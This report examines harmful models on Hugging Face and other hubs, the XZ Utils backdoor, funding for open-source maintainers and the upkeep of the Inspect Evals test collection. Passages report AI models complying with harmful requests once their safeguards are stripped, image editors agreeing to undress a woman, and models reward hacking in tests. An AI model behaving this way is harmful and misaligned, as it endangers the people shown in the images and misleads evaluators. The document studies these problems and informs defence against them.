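The better argument for leaving these models up is that some people need them. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about how easy the models are to get but accepts that they help security professionals look for weaknesses. A model that refuses questions about an attack isn't much use for testing a defence against it. The developer of one tool for altering models says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, though the developer has an interest in believing this.

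Removal also does little to stop a capable attacker, because anyone with the right skills can cheaply alter a model at home.

But a capable security team that needs an unrestricted model can also make one, so removing the ready-made versions would delay its work rather than end it. Removal would mostly cut off people who can't alter a model themselves. They include students and small security teams, but also the casual attackers whom removal is most likely to stop. Woodward similarly distinguishes a determined criminal who strips out the safeguards from a website that gives the result to everyone.

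The potential harm grows as the parent models improve. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that several uploaders have altered. The model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. Known flaws usually have a fix, so these attacks would work mainly on the many people who haven't updated their browsers.

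Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of such models don't justify the risks, 何 reports. Andrew Arditi, a researcher who did early work on how models refuse requests, wants a middle way that lets people customise a model without removing nearly all its limits. One practical compromise for hubs would be a gate with manual approval. But uploaders control the gates, and someone who advertises a model for attacks shouldn't be trusted to decide who can use it.

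### Tools that make fake nude images

The policy is much clearer about sexual images of real people, but Hugging Face has often failed to enforce it there too. People usually make these images with a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts an image model to a particular person or style.

In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that Hugging Face hosted tools for making pornographic images of celebrities, some of them teenagers. Many of the tools had come from Civitai, a hub for image models. Civitai had banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, and its users organised on Discord to save the banned models. They moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

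A Hugging Face spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and encouraged people to report it. The company then removed some of the tools.

A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found one user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of public figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior US judge. None of the tools had an age check. Most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still seemed to be active, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. The company didn't reply before the article came out.

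If Hugging Face removes files but leaves the accounts open, the same people can upload more. Its policy allows it to close accounts, and someone who has posted a dozen tools for making nude images of named women probably understood the rules.

A visitor doesn't even have to download anything, because many image editors run in the browser as Spaces. In June 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics examined them, and Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, describe three tests:

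- They used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video, nearly 500 in all. Only 3% had code to check what came out, and none checked what users put in.
- They gave the models behind nine top-ranked image editors an AI-generated picture of a woman and a single plain request to undress her. Seven complied.
- They set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded requests for a week and returned only an error message. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

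The last figure comes to about 53 requests in one week. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual content. That isn't certain, because they didn't record who sent each request, so one person who got an error and tried 20 wordings would count 20 times. The results show that people send such requests to ordinary image editors, but not what share of users do.

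Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of these tools use safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said it wasn't technically possible to filter every request or scan every image across the platform. *WIRED* reported both replies, according to a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). In the letter, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Delangue to explain the technical limits, say how many tools the company had removed, and describe how a victim can report a tool.

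The claim about filtering is partly convincing. Each Space is a program written by its author, and no single filter could be added to all 1.5 million of them. But unlike a downloaded model, a Space often runs on Hugging Face's own computers, so the company can switch it off for everyone at once. It could also require a safety check in any image editor that it hosts for free. Some Spaces already use a standard check that blocks explicit images. An employee could try one request on each of the nine most prominent image editors in less than a day.

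### Where removed models reappear

Even prompt removal works only if the model doesn't come back. In September 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, published a study of image models made for harmful services on eight hubs. They drew up ten categories of harm from the hubs' own policies, searched with 99 keywords and had GPT-5 classify the results by reading each model's description. They found 23,947 entries:

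| Hub | Entries | Labelled as copies from another hub |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 | None |
| CivArchive | 8,318 | 8,318 |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 | 387 |
| Shakker | 1,015 | None |
| SeaArt | 806 | 750 |
| TensorArt | 781 | 305 |
| Hugging Face | 621 | None |
| ModelScope | 20 | None |

The total counts each version and copy separately, and about 41% of the entries are labelled copies. It also includes any model that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. Most of the models are for sexual content, which Hugging Face generally allows if it involves consenting adults, and 38% involve possible copyright or trademark infringement, such as drawings of cartoon characters. The more serious categories are smaller, with 935 entries for images of real people and 1,105 for minors in sexual contexts.

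GPT-5 also made mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 500 by hand and found that about one in eight of its harm labels was wrong. In one case, it treated a warning against political manipulation as an offer to help with it.

CivArchive preserves models that other hubs have deleted, and it publishes no content policy. Of its 8,318 entries, 997 were models that Civitai had removed but anyone could still get. Many Civitai models appeared on CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, which suggests a rush to save them.

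CivArchive relies on other sites to store its files, mainly Hugging Face, where its upload instructions direct people. Wang and colleagues followed the links and found 3,820 model files in 942 Hugging Face repositories, uploaded by 424 accounts. That is about six times the 621 entries found by the keyword search. About 80% of the repositories had a blank model card or none at all, so a search for suspicious words would miss them. The descriptions and download links are on CivArchive, so a visitor to Hugging Face would see just a list of file names.

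Users can't report a model if nothing on the page tells them what it does, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on user reports. Hugging Face could search for repositories with hundreds of image add-ons and no model card without waiting for a report, since that combination is unusual. About a third of the 942 repositories held more than 100 files.

### Shared lists and who sets the rules

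Wang and colleagues propose that hubs tell each other which models they have removed. One way would be to share hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and identical files always have the same hash. If Civitai removed a model and shared its hash, Hugging Face could automatically check every new upload for a match without anyone viewing the content.

A shared list of file hashes would probably catch many archived copies, since archivists want to preserve the original file. Two repositories in the study had the same 9,982 files. But changing a single number in a model changes its hash, so anyone who wanted to evade the list could do so in seconds. CivArchive would also have little reason to join, but if Hugging Face used the list, it would still affect the files CivArchive stores there.

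A more basic objection is that a shared list would spread each hub's decisions to all the others, and those decisions aren't always fair. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar models of President Joe Biden. A co-founder personally removed one of the Xi models, citing rules against political uses and against impersonation without consent. If other hubs had copied that decision automatically, they would have removed a joke about Xi while leaving similar jokes about Biden up.

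Hugging Face is a private company, but so many developers rely on it that its rules work a bit like public ones. Users have no vote on who writes those rules. Civitai banned models of real people because of payment companies, which are even further from public control. If Nvidia's pending purchase of Hugging Face goes through, a chipmaker will have the final say over which models stay on the largest hub.

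Hubs need some private rules, since a hub without any would end up like CivArchive. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says the company weighs the tensions in each case, in discussion with its community. This allows for context, but makes it hard to predict the company's decisions or tell whether it treats uploaders alike. Publishing the reasons for each removal would help with both problems. Hubs could also include those reasons in a shared list. They could limit the list to categories where they largely agree, such as sexual content involving minors, and have a person decide on everything else.

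### Legal duties to remove content

The law already settles some of these decisions for hubs, although most of the relevant law covers images rather than the models that generate them.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act appears to apply to hubs because they mainly host content from users, so a hub would have to remove a fake nude from a model's sample pictures after such a request. The rule probably doesn't cover the model itself, because a model is not an image. US companies must also report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house when they learn of it, but they don't have to search for it.

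The EU's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content. Hubs must accept reports of it, decide on them and give uploaders reasons for any removal. Larger platforms must also offer an appeal. A hub that knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly can become liable for it, but the Act doesn't require hubs to monitor everything that users upload. Britain's Online Safety Act also requires sites to take down illegal content once they know about it.

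Lawmakers have started to target the tools as well. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images without consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban will start on 2 December 2026 if the EU's member governments formally adopt it. The safeguards requirement could matter a lot for Spaces, since so few have safeguards. It is less clear whether the ban would apply to a hub that only stores someone else's model. Britain has passed a law against distributing such tools but had not brought it into force by June, according to Transformer, and the United States had no explicit ban.

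Australia goes furthest in treating hubs as a separate category. Its online safety standards, in force since December 2024, give "model distribution platforms" duties concerning child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy has a matching clause, apparently for Australian users, which says that before they upload a model they must reduce the risk that it could generate such material. The Australian regulator, eSafety, still warns on its *Hugging Face* page of reports that users have uploaded models for making sexual images of people without their consent.

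Regulators may soon test how far the European rules go. After the AI Forensics findings, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

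## The XZ Utils backdoor and the funds that pay maintainers

In March 2024 a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression library that many Linux systems use. The attacker had spent more than two years helping the library's only maintainer, who was overworked and unpaid and gradually shared control of the project. Several funds now pay people to maintain important software. The money can give maintainers time to check code, but it is small relative to the amount of work, which AI-generated bug reports have greatly increased since 2025.

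The safety tools on model hubs need the same kind of upkeep as non-AI software like XZ Utils. For example, Hugging Face employs the two core maintainers of safetensors. If an attacker took over that library, they could put a backdoor in the program that reads model files, and users would be at risk even though the files themselves contain no program code.

### How a stranger gained control

The attack on XZ Utils began in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024). More improvements followed, and Lasse Collin, who had led the project since its start, accepted several of them.

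In the spring of 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project over to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

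By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and by March 2023 Tan was publishing releases. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as co-maintainer, no longer needed anyone's approval to add code. Tan also redirected a Google testing service's bug alerts so that they no longer went only to Collin.

In February 2024 Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor hidden among its test files. The script that installed it was only in the release package, so someone reading the public code repository wouldn't have seen it. Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other versions of Linux connect XZ's code to the program that handles remote logins. On those systems, the attacker could have run any command without logging in. Schneier (2024) notes in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that nobody knows which commands the attacker planned to run.

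About a month later Andres Freund, a programmer who wasn't looking for an attack, noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processor time. He traced the problem to XZ and published a warning on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but not their standard releases.

### Whether pay would have stopped it

Collin's lack of time made the attack easier, because he needed the help Tan offered and nobody else had both the time and the expertise to check Tan's work. A paid second maintainer would have given Collin less reason to rely on a stranger and could have reviewed each release.

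But a paid maintainer could have been deceived too. By 2024 Tan had done more than two years of good work, and many companies would have hired someone with that record. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, compares the XZ backdoor with the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through JavaScript packages. In both cases the malicious releases came from accounts that the projects already trusted. Chiang argues that projects lack both reviewers and proper control over who can publish, so money would help only if it paid for those things.

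XZ is also a single case, so it can't show how often attackers target volunteers or whether projects with paid staff are safer. Cox described it as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software.

### How many maintainers work for free

The usual estimate is that 60% of open-source maintainers are not paid for their work. It comes from a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that sold businesses support for open-source software and paid maintainers to provide it (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*). Tidelift had a commercial interest in the problem, and maintainers chose whether to answer, so the true share could be quite different. Some unpaid maintainers have well-paid programming jobs and enjoy the project as a hobby.

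Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports on an earlier Tidelift survey, from late 2022, in which 22% of maintainers said they had quit a project and another 36% said they had considered it. The most common reasons were competing priorities (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%). Thirty-eight percent said they weren't paid enough to make the work worthwhile, up from 32% in the previous survey. Pay might also help with competing priorities if it lets maintainers give up other work, but it is unlikely to restore lost interest.

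There is less evidence on what maintainers stop doing first. On curl, a widely used program for transferring data, security work has displaced new development. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 14 November 2026 that making room to improve the software had become a challenge. Volunteers on a smaller project might instead let security reports wait, since nobody can require them to answer.

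Companies spend a lot on open source, mostly by letting staff work on it. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard, extrapolated from a survey of about 500 organisations to estimate the total at about $7.7 billion a year. Some 86% of that was the time of employees and contractors, which leaves roughly $1.1 billion in cash. Employers assign staff to software that matters to their own business, so the free-rider problem remains for a small library like XZ, which can be essential to thousands of companies without being a priority for any of them.

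### Four ways to pay for maintenance

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency uses federal money to pay for work on software that many other programs depend on. It began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, and by the end of 2024 it had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects. Its staff choose the projects and agree on specific tasks, such as fixing security flaws or clearing a backlog. Tax funding avoids the free-rider problem because nobody can opt out, but the budget depends on politicians, and a project needs new money once the agreed tasks are done.

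Alpha-Omega is an industry fund within the Linux Foundation. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) paid for its work in its early years, according to Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million in total, the Linux Foundation (2026) reported. Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* breaks down the $7 million or so that it paid out in 2025:

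- more than $3.5 million for security engineers at major open-source foundations;
- $1.75 million for package registries, the sites from which programmers download shared code;
- $1.25 million for over 60 security audits, or about $21,000 each.

Alpha-Omega therefore pays mainly for security specialists. A volunteer who needs help with ordinary upkeep, such as answering users or updating old code, would probably have to find it elsewhere.

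The Rust Foundation Maintainers Fund covers ordinary upkeep of the Rust programming language (Rust Foundation, 2025). Companies and individuals can donate, and the money goes only to Rust maintainers. According to *Help Fund the People Who Build Rust*, when there is enough money, a team from the Rust project invites applications and compares the candidates with the project's needs. The Foundation then makes offers, including contracts for experienced maintainers to concentrate on maintenance. The fund aims to create stable, long-term roles, but the Foundation hasn't announced how much money the fund has or how long a contract lasts.

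The team behind ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, tried a much smaller program. From 2022 it set aside $1,000 a month, and later 10% of its monthly income, for outsiders who made useful contributions. The team decided which contributions qualified, and these could include documentation or answering questions as well as code. ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) reports payments of $51,180 from 2022 to 2025, almost half in 2025.

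| Fund | Source of money | Who chooses | Main use | How long support lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Agency | German government | Agency staff | Agreed tasks on widely used software | Until the tasks are done |
| Alpha-Omega | Technology companies | Fund and its backers | Security engineers and audits | Varies by grant |
| Rust Foundation Maintainers Fund | Companies and individuals | Rust project team and Foundation | Maintainers' time | Intended to be long-term |
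| ESLint contributor pool | Project's own income | ESLint team | Finished contributions | One payment at a time |

Small charitable grants are another option, and Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests, has relied on them.

Funders usually measure the work they paid for rather than whether the software became safer. For example, according to daily.dev, GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund counts 191 newly published vulnerabilities and more than 600 leaked passwords and keys dealt with. These fixes are useful, but a high count could reflect careful searching or very poor software. A better test would compare funded projects with similar unfunded ones on how quickly they fixed serious flaws and whether their maintainers were still active two years later.

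### When the bug reports got better

AI has made bug reports much easier to write, but a maintainer still has to check each one. At first many of the reports were junk, and in 2025 Stenberg described curl as overwhelmed by AI-generated reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped offering rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. The number of reports then fell, although Stenberg warned in his *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026 that it was too early to tell whether the drop would last.

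By April, junk reports had largely stopped arriving and good ones were increasing, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg put the rate of reports at double that of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In his *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026, he wrote that about ten new reports a day had arrived during one particularly bad stretch that month.

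Better reports can mean more work for maintainers, who can close a false report after checking it but have to fix a real flaw, explain it publicly and put out a new release. curl published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release, and Stenberg then made 55 patches for three older versions, according to his *Daniel's week* email of 16 October 2026.

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). He suggested that each report might take two to eight hours to handle. Three reports a week would take 6 to 24 hours, which a small team could manage. Ten a day would take 140 to 560 hours a week, which is full-time work for 3.5 to 14 people. Maintainers can reject some reports much faster, but few projects have close to 14 people.

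Since 26 October curl has handled less serious flaws in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes the change as a survival strategy for maintainers who are "strained, overloaded". Attackers can read about a public flaw before there is a fix, so curl still keeps the most serious reports private.

Code contributions have increased too. Zorz reports that in a Linux Foundation survey of 234 maintainers and contributors, people running large projects estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines bad code with AI-written code that may be good. Respondents on large projects worried most about burnout, while those on smaller projects worried more about code quality.

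AI also helps projects. In his *Daniel's week* email of 5 December 2026, Stenberg reported that curl had merged code from more people in 2026 than in any previous year, and credited AI with giving many of them the confidence to contribute. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey used AI tools to help check submissions. But people still approve every change to curl, so each new contributor adds to the reviewing work.

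### What AI companies have given

In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave a combined $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, partly to help with this work. AWS gave $2.5 million of that. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in the Linux Foundation announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He argued that OpenSSF could also help maintainers sort through the reports.

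Alpha-Omega wants to help at least 10,000 important projects use AI for security. If $12.5 million were split evenly among 10,000 projects, each would get $1,250. The same money would buy about 600 audits at Alpha-Omega's average price for 2025. It can therefore pay for shared tools and advice for many projects, or for people's time on a few.

Since May 2026, Alpha-Omega has paid for security engineers to work inside open-source communities such as Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel, according to its *SEIRs*. The engineers check reports before passing them on and help write the fixes, which reduces maintainers' workload.

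AI companies also make in-kind contributions, though some of these add work. Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by October 2026 but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service scans participating projects for free and sends them the results without human review. When curl joined, it received 45 findings at once. Stenberg and his colleagues counted five as confirmed vulnerabilities and almost all the rest as ordinary bugs. Another 25 arrived in early December, just before a release, and the team put them off until afterwards.

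These scans are still valuable, since attackers can use AI to look for the same flaws. But a free scan shifts much of the checking from the AI company to the project. Other schemes do more of that work before reports reach maintainers. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, removes duplicate reports and writes patches. By June it had produced more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). A maintainer still has to check a finished patch, as XZ showed, but that is usually less work than writing one.

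### Whether more pay would solve the problem

Pay isn't enough by itself. Stenberg has worked on curl full-time since 2019, for a company that sells support for it, and was still close to his limit in 2026. A salary gives one person more hours for the project, but not enough if the number of reports doubles each year. Hiring a second person would help curl more than giving Stenberg a raise, if the project could find someone suitable. Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will lose its current maintainers in April 2027. In October Stenberg thought it unlikely that a skilled new team would appear in time.

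Some people worry that pay drives out volunteers, which economists call crowding out. Someone who enjoys helping for free may lose interest once they are paid, especially if the pay is low. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment in which students who collected charity donations for nothing raised more than students who received 1% or 10% of what they collected. Those on 10% raised more than those on 1%. The experiment covered a short task, though, so its results may not apply to maintaining a software library for 20 years.

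ESLint's experience doesn't fit simple crowding out. Contributions grew while the pool was running, and some paid contributors later joined the team. Most first-time contributors hadn't heard of the pool, so it probably did more to keep people than to attract them. ESLint closed it in November 2026 because checking who deserved the money had become unpleasant extra work. The team didn't want to pay for AI-generated code but could no longer reliably identify it, and people kept accusing contributors of using AI.

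Rewards for bug reports can attract people who have no interest in the project. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling complains that users of AI agents want quick cash and don't care about the maintainers. But curl received record numbers of reports after it stopped paying for them, so money can't have been the main cause of the high volume.

Both cases suggest paying for maintainers' time instead of for each piece of work. AI can produce an almost unlimited number of code changes and bug reports, so paying a fixed price for each one encourages abuse. Projects are short of people they trust to decide which changes to accept, and contracts like those planned for Rust would pay people to do that work.

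A stronger objection is that funds favour projects that are already well known. Alpha-Omega looks for critical software. Anthropic's scanner accepts established projects with many users and, according to *OSS Scanner*, is meant for those that can already keep up with serious reports. XZ Utils had many users but lacked that capacity. Funders can partly correct for this by looking for software that many programs depend on and only one person maintains. That approach would have identified XZ, but it would miss most AI safety tools. A test for dangerous model behaviour may have only a few dozen users and still be important, because those users decide whether to release a model.

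Funders can also steer the work without giving orders. The $12.5 million is meant first to help projects use AI to find and fix flaws, and several of the donors sell that AI. This may well be the right priority, and Alpha-Omega says it won't judge success by how much AI the projects adopt. But maintainers who would rather have a colleague than a new tool didn't get to choose how the money would be used. The companies behind Alpha-Omega have had a formal role from early on, and Alpha-Omega (2024) presented its small group of "continuing stakeholders" as a way to keep decisions efficient. The Rust fund, by contrast, involves the project's team in choosing candidates, so a company can pay for a maintainer's time without picking the maintainer.

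## Inspect Evals and its search for stable funding

Inspect Evals is a free collection of more than 120 AI tests. It has far fewer users than XZ Utils, but some are government institutes that test new models before release. Volunteers wrote many of the tests, and a small team has kept the collection running on short contracts and donations. In 2026 the team stopped accepting code from most outsiders.

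### The framework and the collection

Inspect Evals runs its tests on Inspect, a separate piece of software with which it is often confused. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, released Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, whose founder JJ Allaire created the software. Inspect does a similar job to the LM Evaluation Harness and can also test agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. It runs the model's code in an isolated container, scores the result and keeps a log.

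Inspect Evals supplies the questions, tools and scoring rules that Inspect needs to run tests researchers have already published. The Institute built the collection with Arcadia Impact, a London AI safety organisation, and Canada's Vector Institute. In November 2024, Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that many organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review.

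Inspect has attracted the broader support of the two. More than 240 people have contributed to it, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, and the testing organisation METR has built its own platform on it. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, replaced its in-house framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. It accepted the risk that outside maintainers may not prioritise the features it needs, as it explained in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*.

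A separate team runs Inspect Evals. In 2025 the team sorted the tests into nine categories, and only one, safeguards, was mainly about whether a model behaves safely. Most of the others measure ability, although some abilities, such as hacking, matter a lot for safety.

### How a published test becomes an entry

*scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) contains 394 problems in analysing single-cell RNA data, which show which genes are active in individual cells. Inspect Evals prefers tests that come from a credible source, still challenge the best models and have published results for comparison. It accepted a version of scBench that spring.

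Someone first had to port the test, which means rewriting it to run on Inspect. The finished entry, Inspect Evals' *scBench*, shows how many separate pieces that involves:

- The full set of problems isn't public, so the entry has only 30 of the 394.
- Each problem comes with a large data file, which the software downloads from Hugging Face into the container.
- The model works through mini-SWE-agent, the same program that the original researchers used. If the user hasn't installed the software for this, a simpler substitute gives the model different tools and messages.
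- Five kinds of scoring rule check the model's answer file. A model that puts the right answer in the chat but doesn't write the file gets no credit.

By April 2026, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* also required contributors to submit three kinds of document: an assessment of whether the test's name matched what it measured, a summary of the code's quality, and analyses of the logs from each model tested. Contributors could have AI agents draft all of these documents. A human maintainer then read the code and asked for fixes before accepting it.

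Even a careful port differs from the original. Inspect cuts off a tool's output after 16 kilobytes by default, while the original scBench allowed about a megabyte, so a model that prints a long table may see only part of it. The default time limit of ten minutes is a worse problem because it includes the download, which averages about four minutes the first time and can take ten. A model could fail a problem before starting it. The entry warns users about this and explains how to raise the limit.

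### Volunteers in five-week cohorts

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the team's first eight months, when the collection grew to more than 70 tests. Many came from volunteer cohorts, which lasted five weeks and had one technical project manager for every 5 to 10 engineers.

The volunteers spent the first week learning the tools. Each then wrote a plan for one test, covering what it measured, how to score it and how to check the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before any coding began, to catch any misunderstanding of the original paper early. Each volunteer then drafted the test, had it reviewed again and submitted the final version with a report of its results. The volunteers worked in pairs and ran each other's tests on part of the data.

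The volunteers were unpaid, but Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, paid for coordinating the cohorts, and the Institute paid for development and maintenance. The scheme also helped with recruitment. Matt Fisher, a software engineer with 20 years' experience, joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and became the project's main senior engineer, on a paid contract, in January 2025.

But every test a cohort finished added to the maintenance work. Automated checks covered only basic faults, so somebody had to repeat the manual checks whenever a test's code changed.

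### What went wrong when people ported tests

The maintainers ran leading models on part of each new test and compared the scores with the original results. They treated a difference of more than 5% as a reason to investigate. Differences this large were fairly common, usually because the original researchers hadn't published details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

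Abbas and colleagues also found bugs in the code of some researchers' own versions, so a faithful copy would have reproduced them. Broken tools could also make a capable model look weak. Maintainers read the logs to check that a strong model or a person could complete the tasks, and to look for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

Sampling made the 5% rule less reliable. Contributors were supposed to run the whole test if they could, but many ran only a random sample, up to $100 of computing or 10–20% of the questions. Suppose the original score was 60% and a contributor runs a perfect port on 100 random questions. The new score will differ from 60% by more than five percentage points about three times in ten, purely by chance. A faulty port could also score within the range by luck. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise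 and can miss rare but important cases.

### How many times to run a test

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so one run can be lucky or unlucky. To decide how many runs are enough, the team first has a model answer 100 random questions 10 times each. It then looks for a number of runs, $K$, that satisfies:

$$\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K} \ll \mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the model's repeated scores on question $i$, and $E[\sigma_i^2]$ is its average over all questions. $\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})$ is the variance between the questions' average scores, which is large when the model scores much higher on some questions than on others. Once the left side is much smaller than the right, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and more runs won't reduce it.

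The standard error makes this easier to see. It measures how much a model's overall score would typically vary if the researchers repeated the test with a different set of similar questions. For $N$ questions it is roughly:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) + E[\sigma_i^2]/K}{N}}$$

Suppose a test has 30 questions, and the trial gives 0.15 for the variance between questions and 0.09 for the average variance within them.

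| Runs ($K$) | $E[\sigma_i^2]/K$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 8.9 points |
| 3 | 0.030 | 7.7 points |
| 5 | 0.018 | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 0.009 | 7.3 points |

The rule has no exact cutoff, but three runs look sensible here. Going from three to ten would more than triple the cost but reduce the standard error by less than half a point. Adding new questions reduces the error far more. Five runs of 30 questions produce 150 answers and a standard error of 7.5 points, while asking 150 different questions once each would reduce it to 4.0.

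When comparing two models, the simplest method is to combine their standard errors:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

In the scBench entry, GPT-5.1 scored 43.3% with a standard error of 9.2 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.0% with a standard error of 8.5 points. The 13.3-point gap has a standard error of 12.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of about −11 to 38 points, so these results don't show which model is better at the task.

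A paired comparison is usually more precise, because it uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. It takes the difference between their scores on each question, and divides the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of questions:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{SD_d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose model A gets 280 of 400 questions right and model B gets 264, a gap of four percentage points. The unpaired standard error is 3.3 points, so the interval includes zero. But suppose also that A alone was right on 36 questions, B alone was right on 20, and the two had the same result on each of the rest. The paired standard error is then 1.9 points, and the interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points, which favours A.

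Maintainers can calculate this only if they keep the result for each question. Abbas and colleagues criticise leaderboards that rank models by average score without standard errors, since small gaps may be noise.

### The Institute's contract and the appeal for $50,000

The Institute had been paying Arcadia Impact to manage Inspect Evals since January 2025. By that autumn, the team had delivered work worth about £110,000. It had also spent some of Arcadia Impact's own money on contractors, because the contract didn't cover everyone the team needed.

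By September the collection had more than 90 tests, and reviewing contributions was taking more and more time. The team asked the Institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. The Institute was short of money and offered £53,000 for September to November. That sum now had to include 20% value-added tax, so it would pay for only 1.2 full-time staff. The Institute advised the team to look for other funding.

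Arcadia Impact then asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. The money would raise the three-month budget to about £90,000 and increase the team to three full-time staff. The team planned to answer users faster, make the tests more reliable, and use the time to find longer-term funders.

Users were already complaining about slow replies. The team aimed to respond to bug reports and new contributions within three days. It estimated that meeting this target more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 engineer-hours, apparently per week, and it expected to have fewer than 45. Without the donation, it would have to cut either the engineers or the managers. Cutting the engineers would nearly stop most reviews and bug fixes.

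The appeal also described users' problems with the tests. Some tests crashed, while others ran but gave misleading scores because of badly configured tools or unnoticed reward hacking. An update to Hugging Face's software stopped some tests from working. Staff at the Institute and at CAISI, its US counterpart, had responded to a request for feedback, and some users didn't trust the tests enough to skip their own checks. The Institute was therefore probably creating extra work for its own researchers by saving on maintenance.

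The appeal reached its target. Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000 and Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000, from budgets that Manifund lets experienced researchers distribute. Both thought a larger funder should take over. Hobbhahn suggested "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars".

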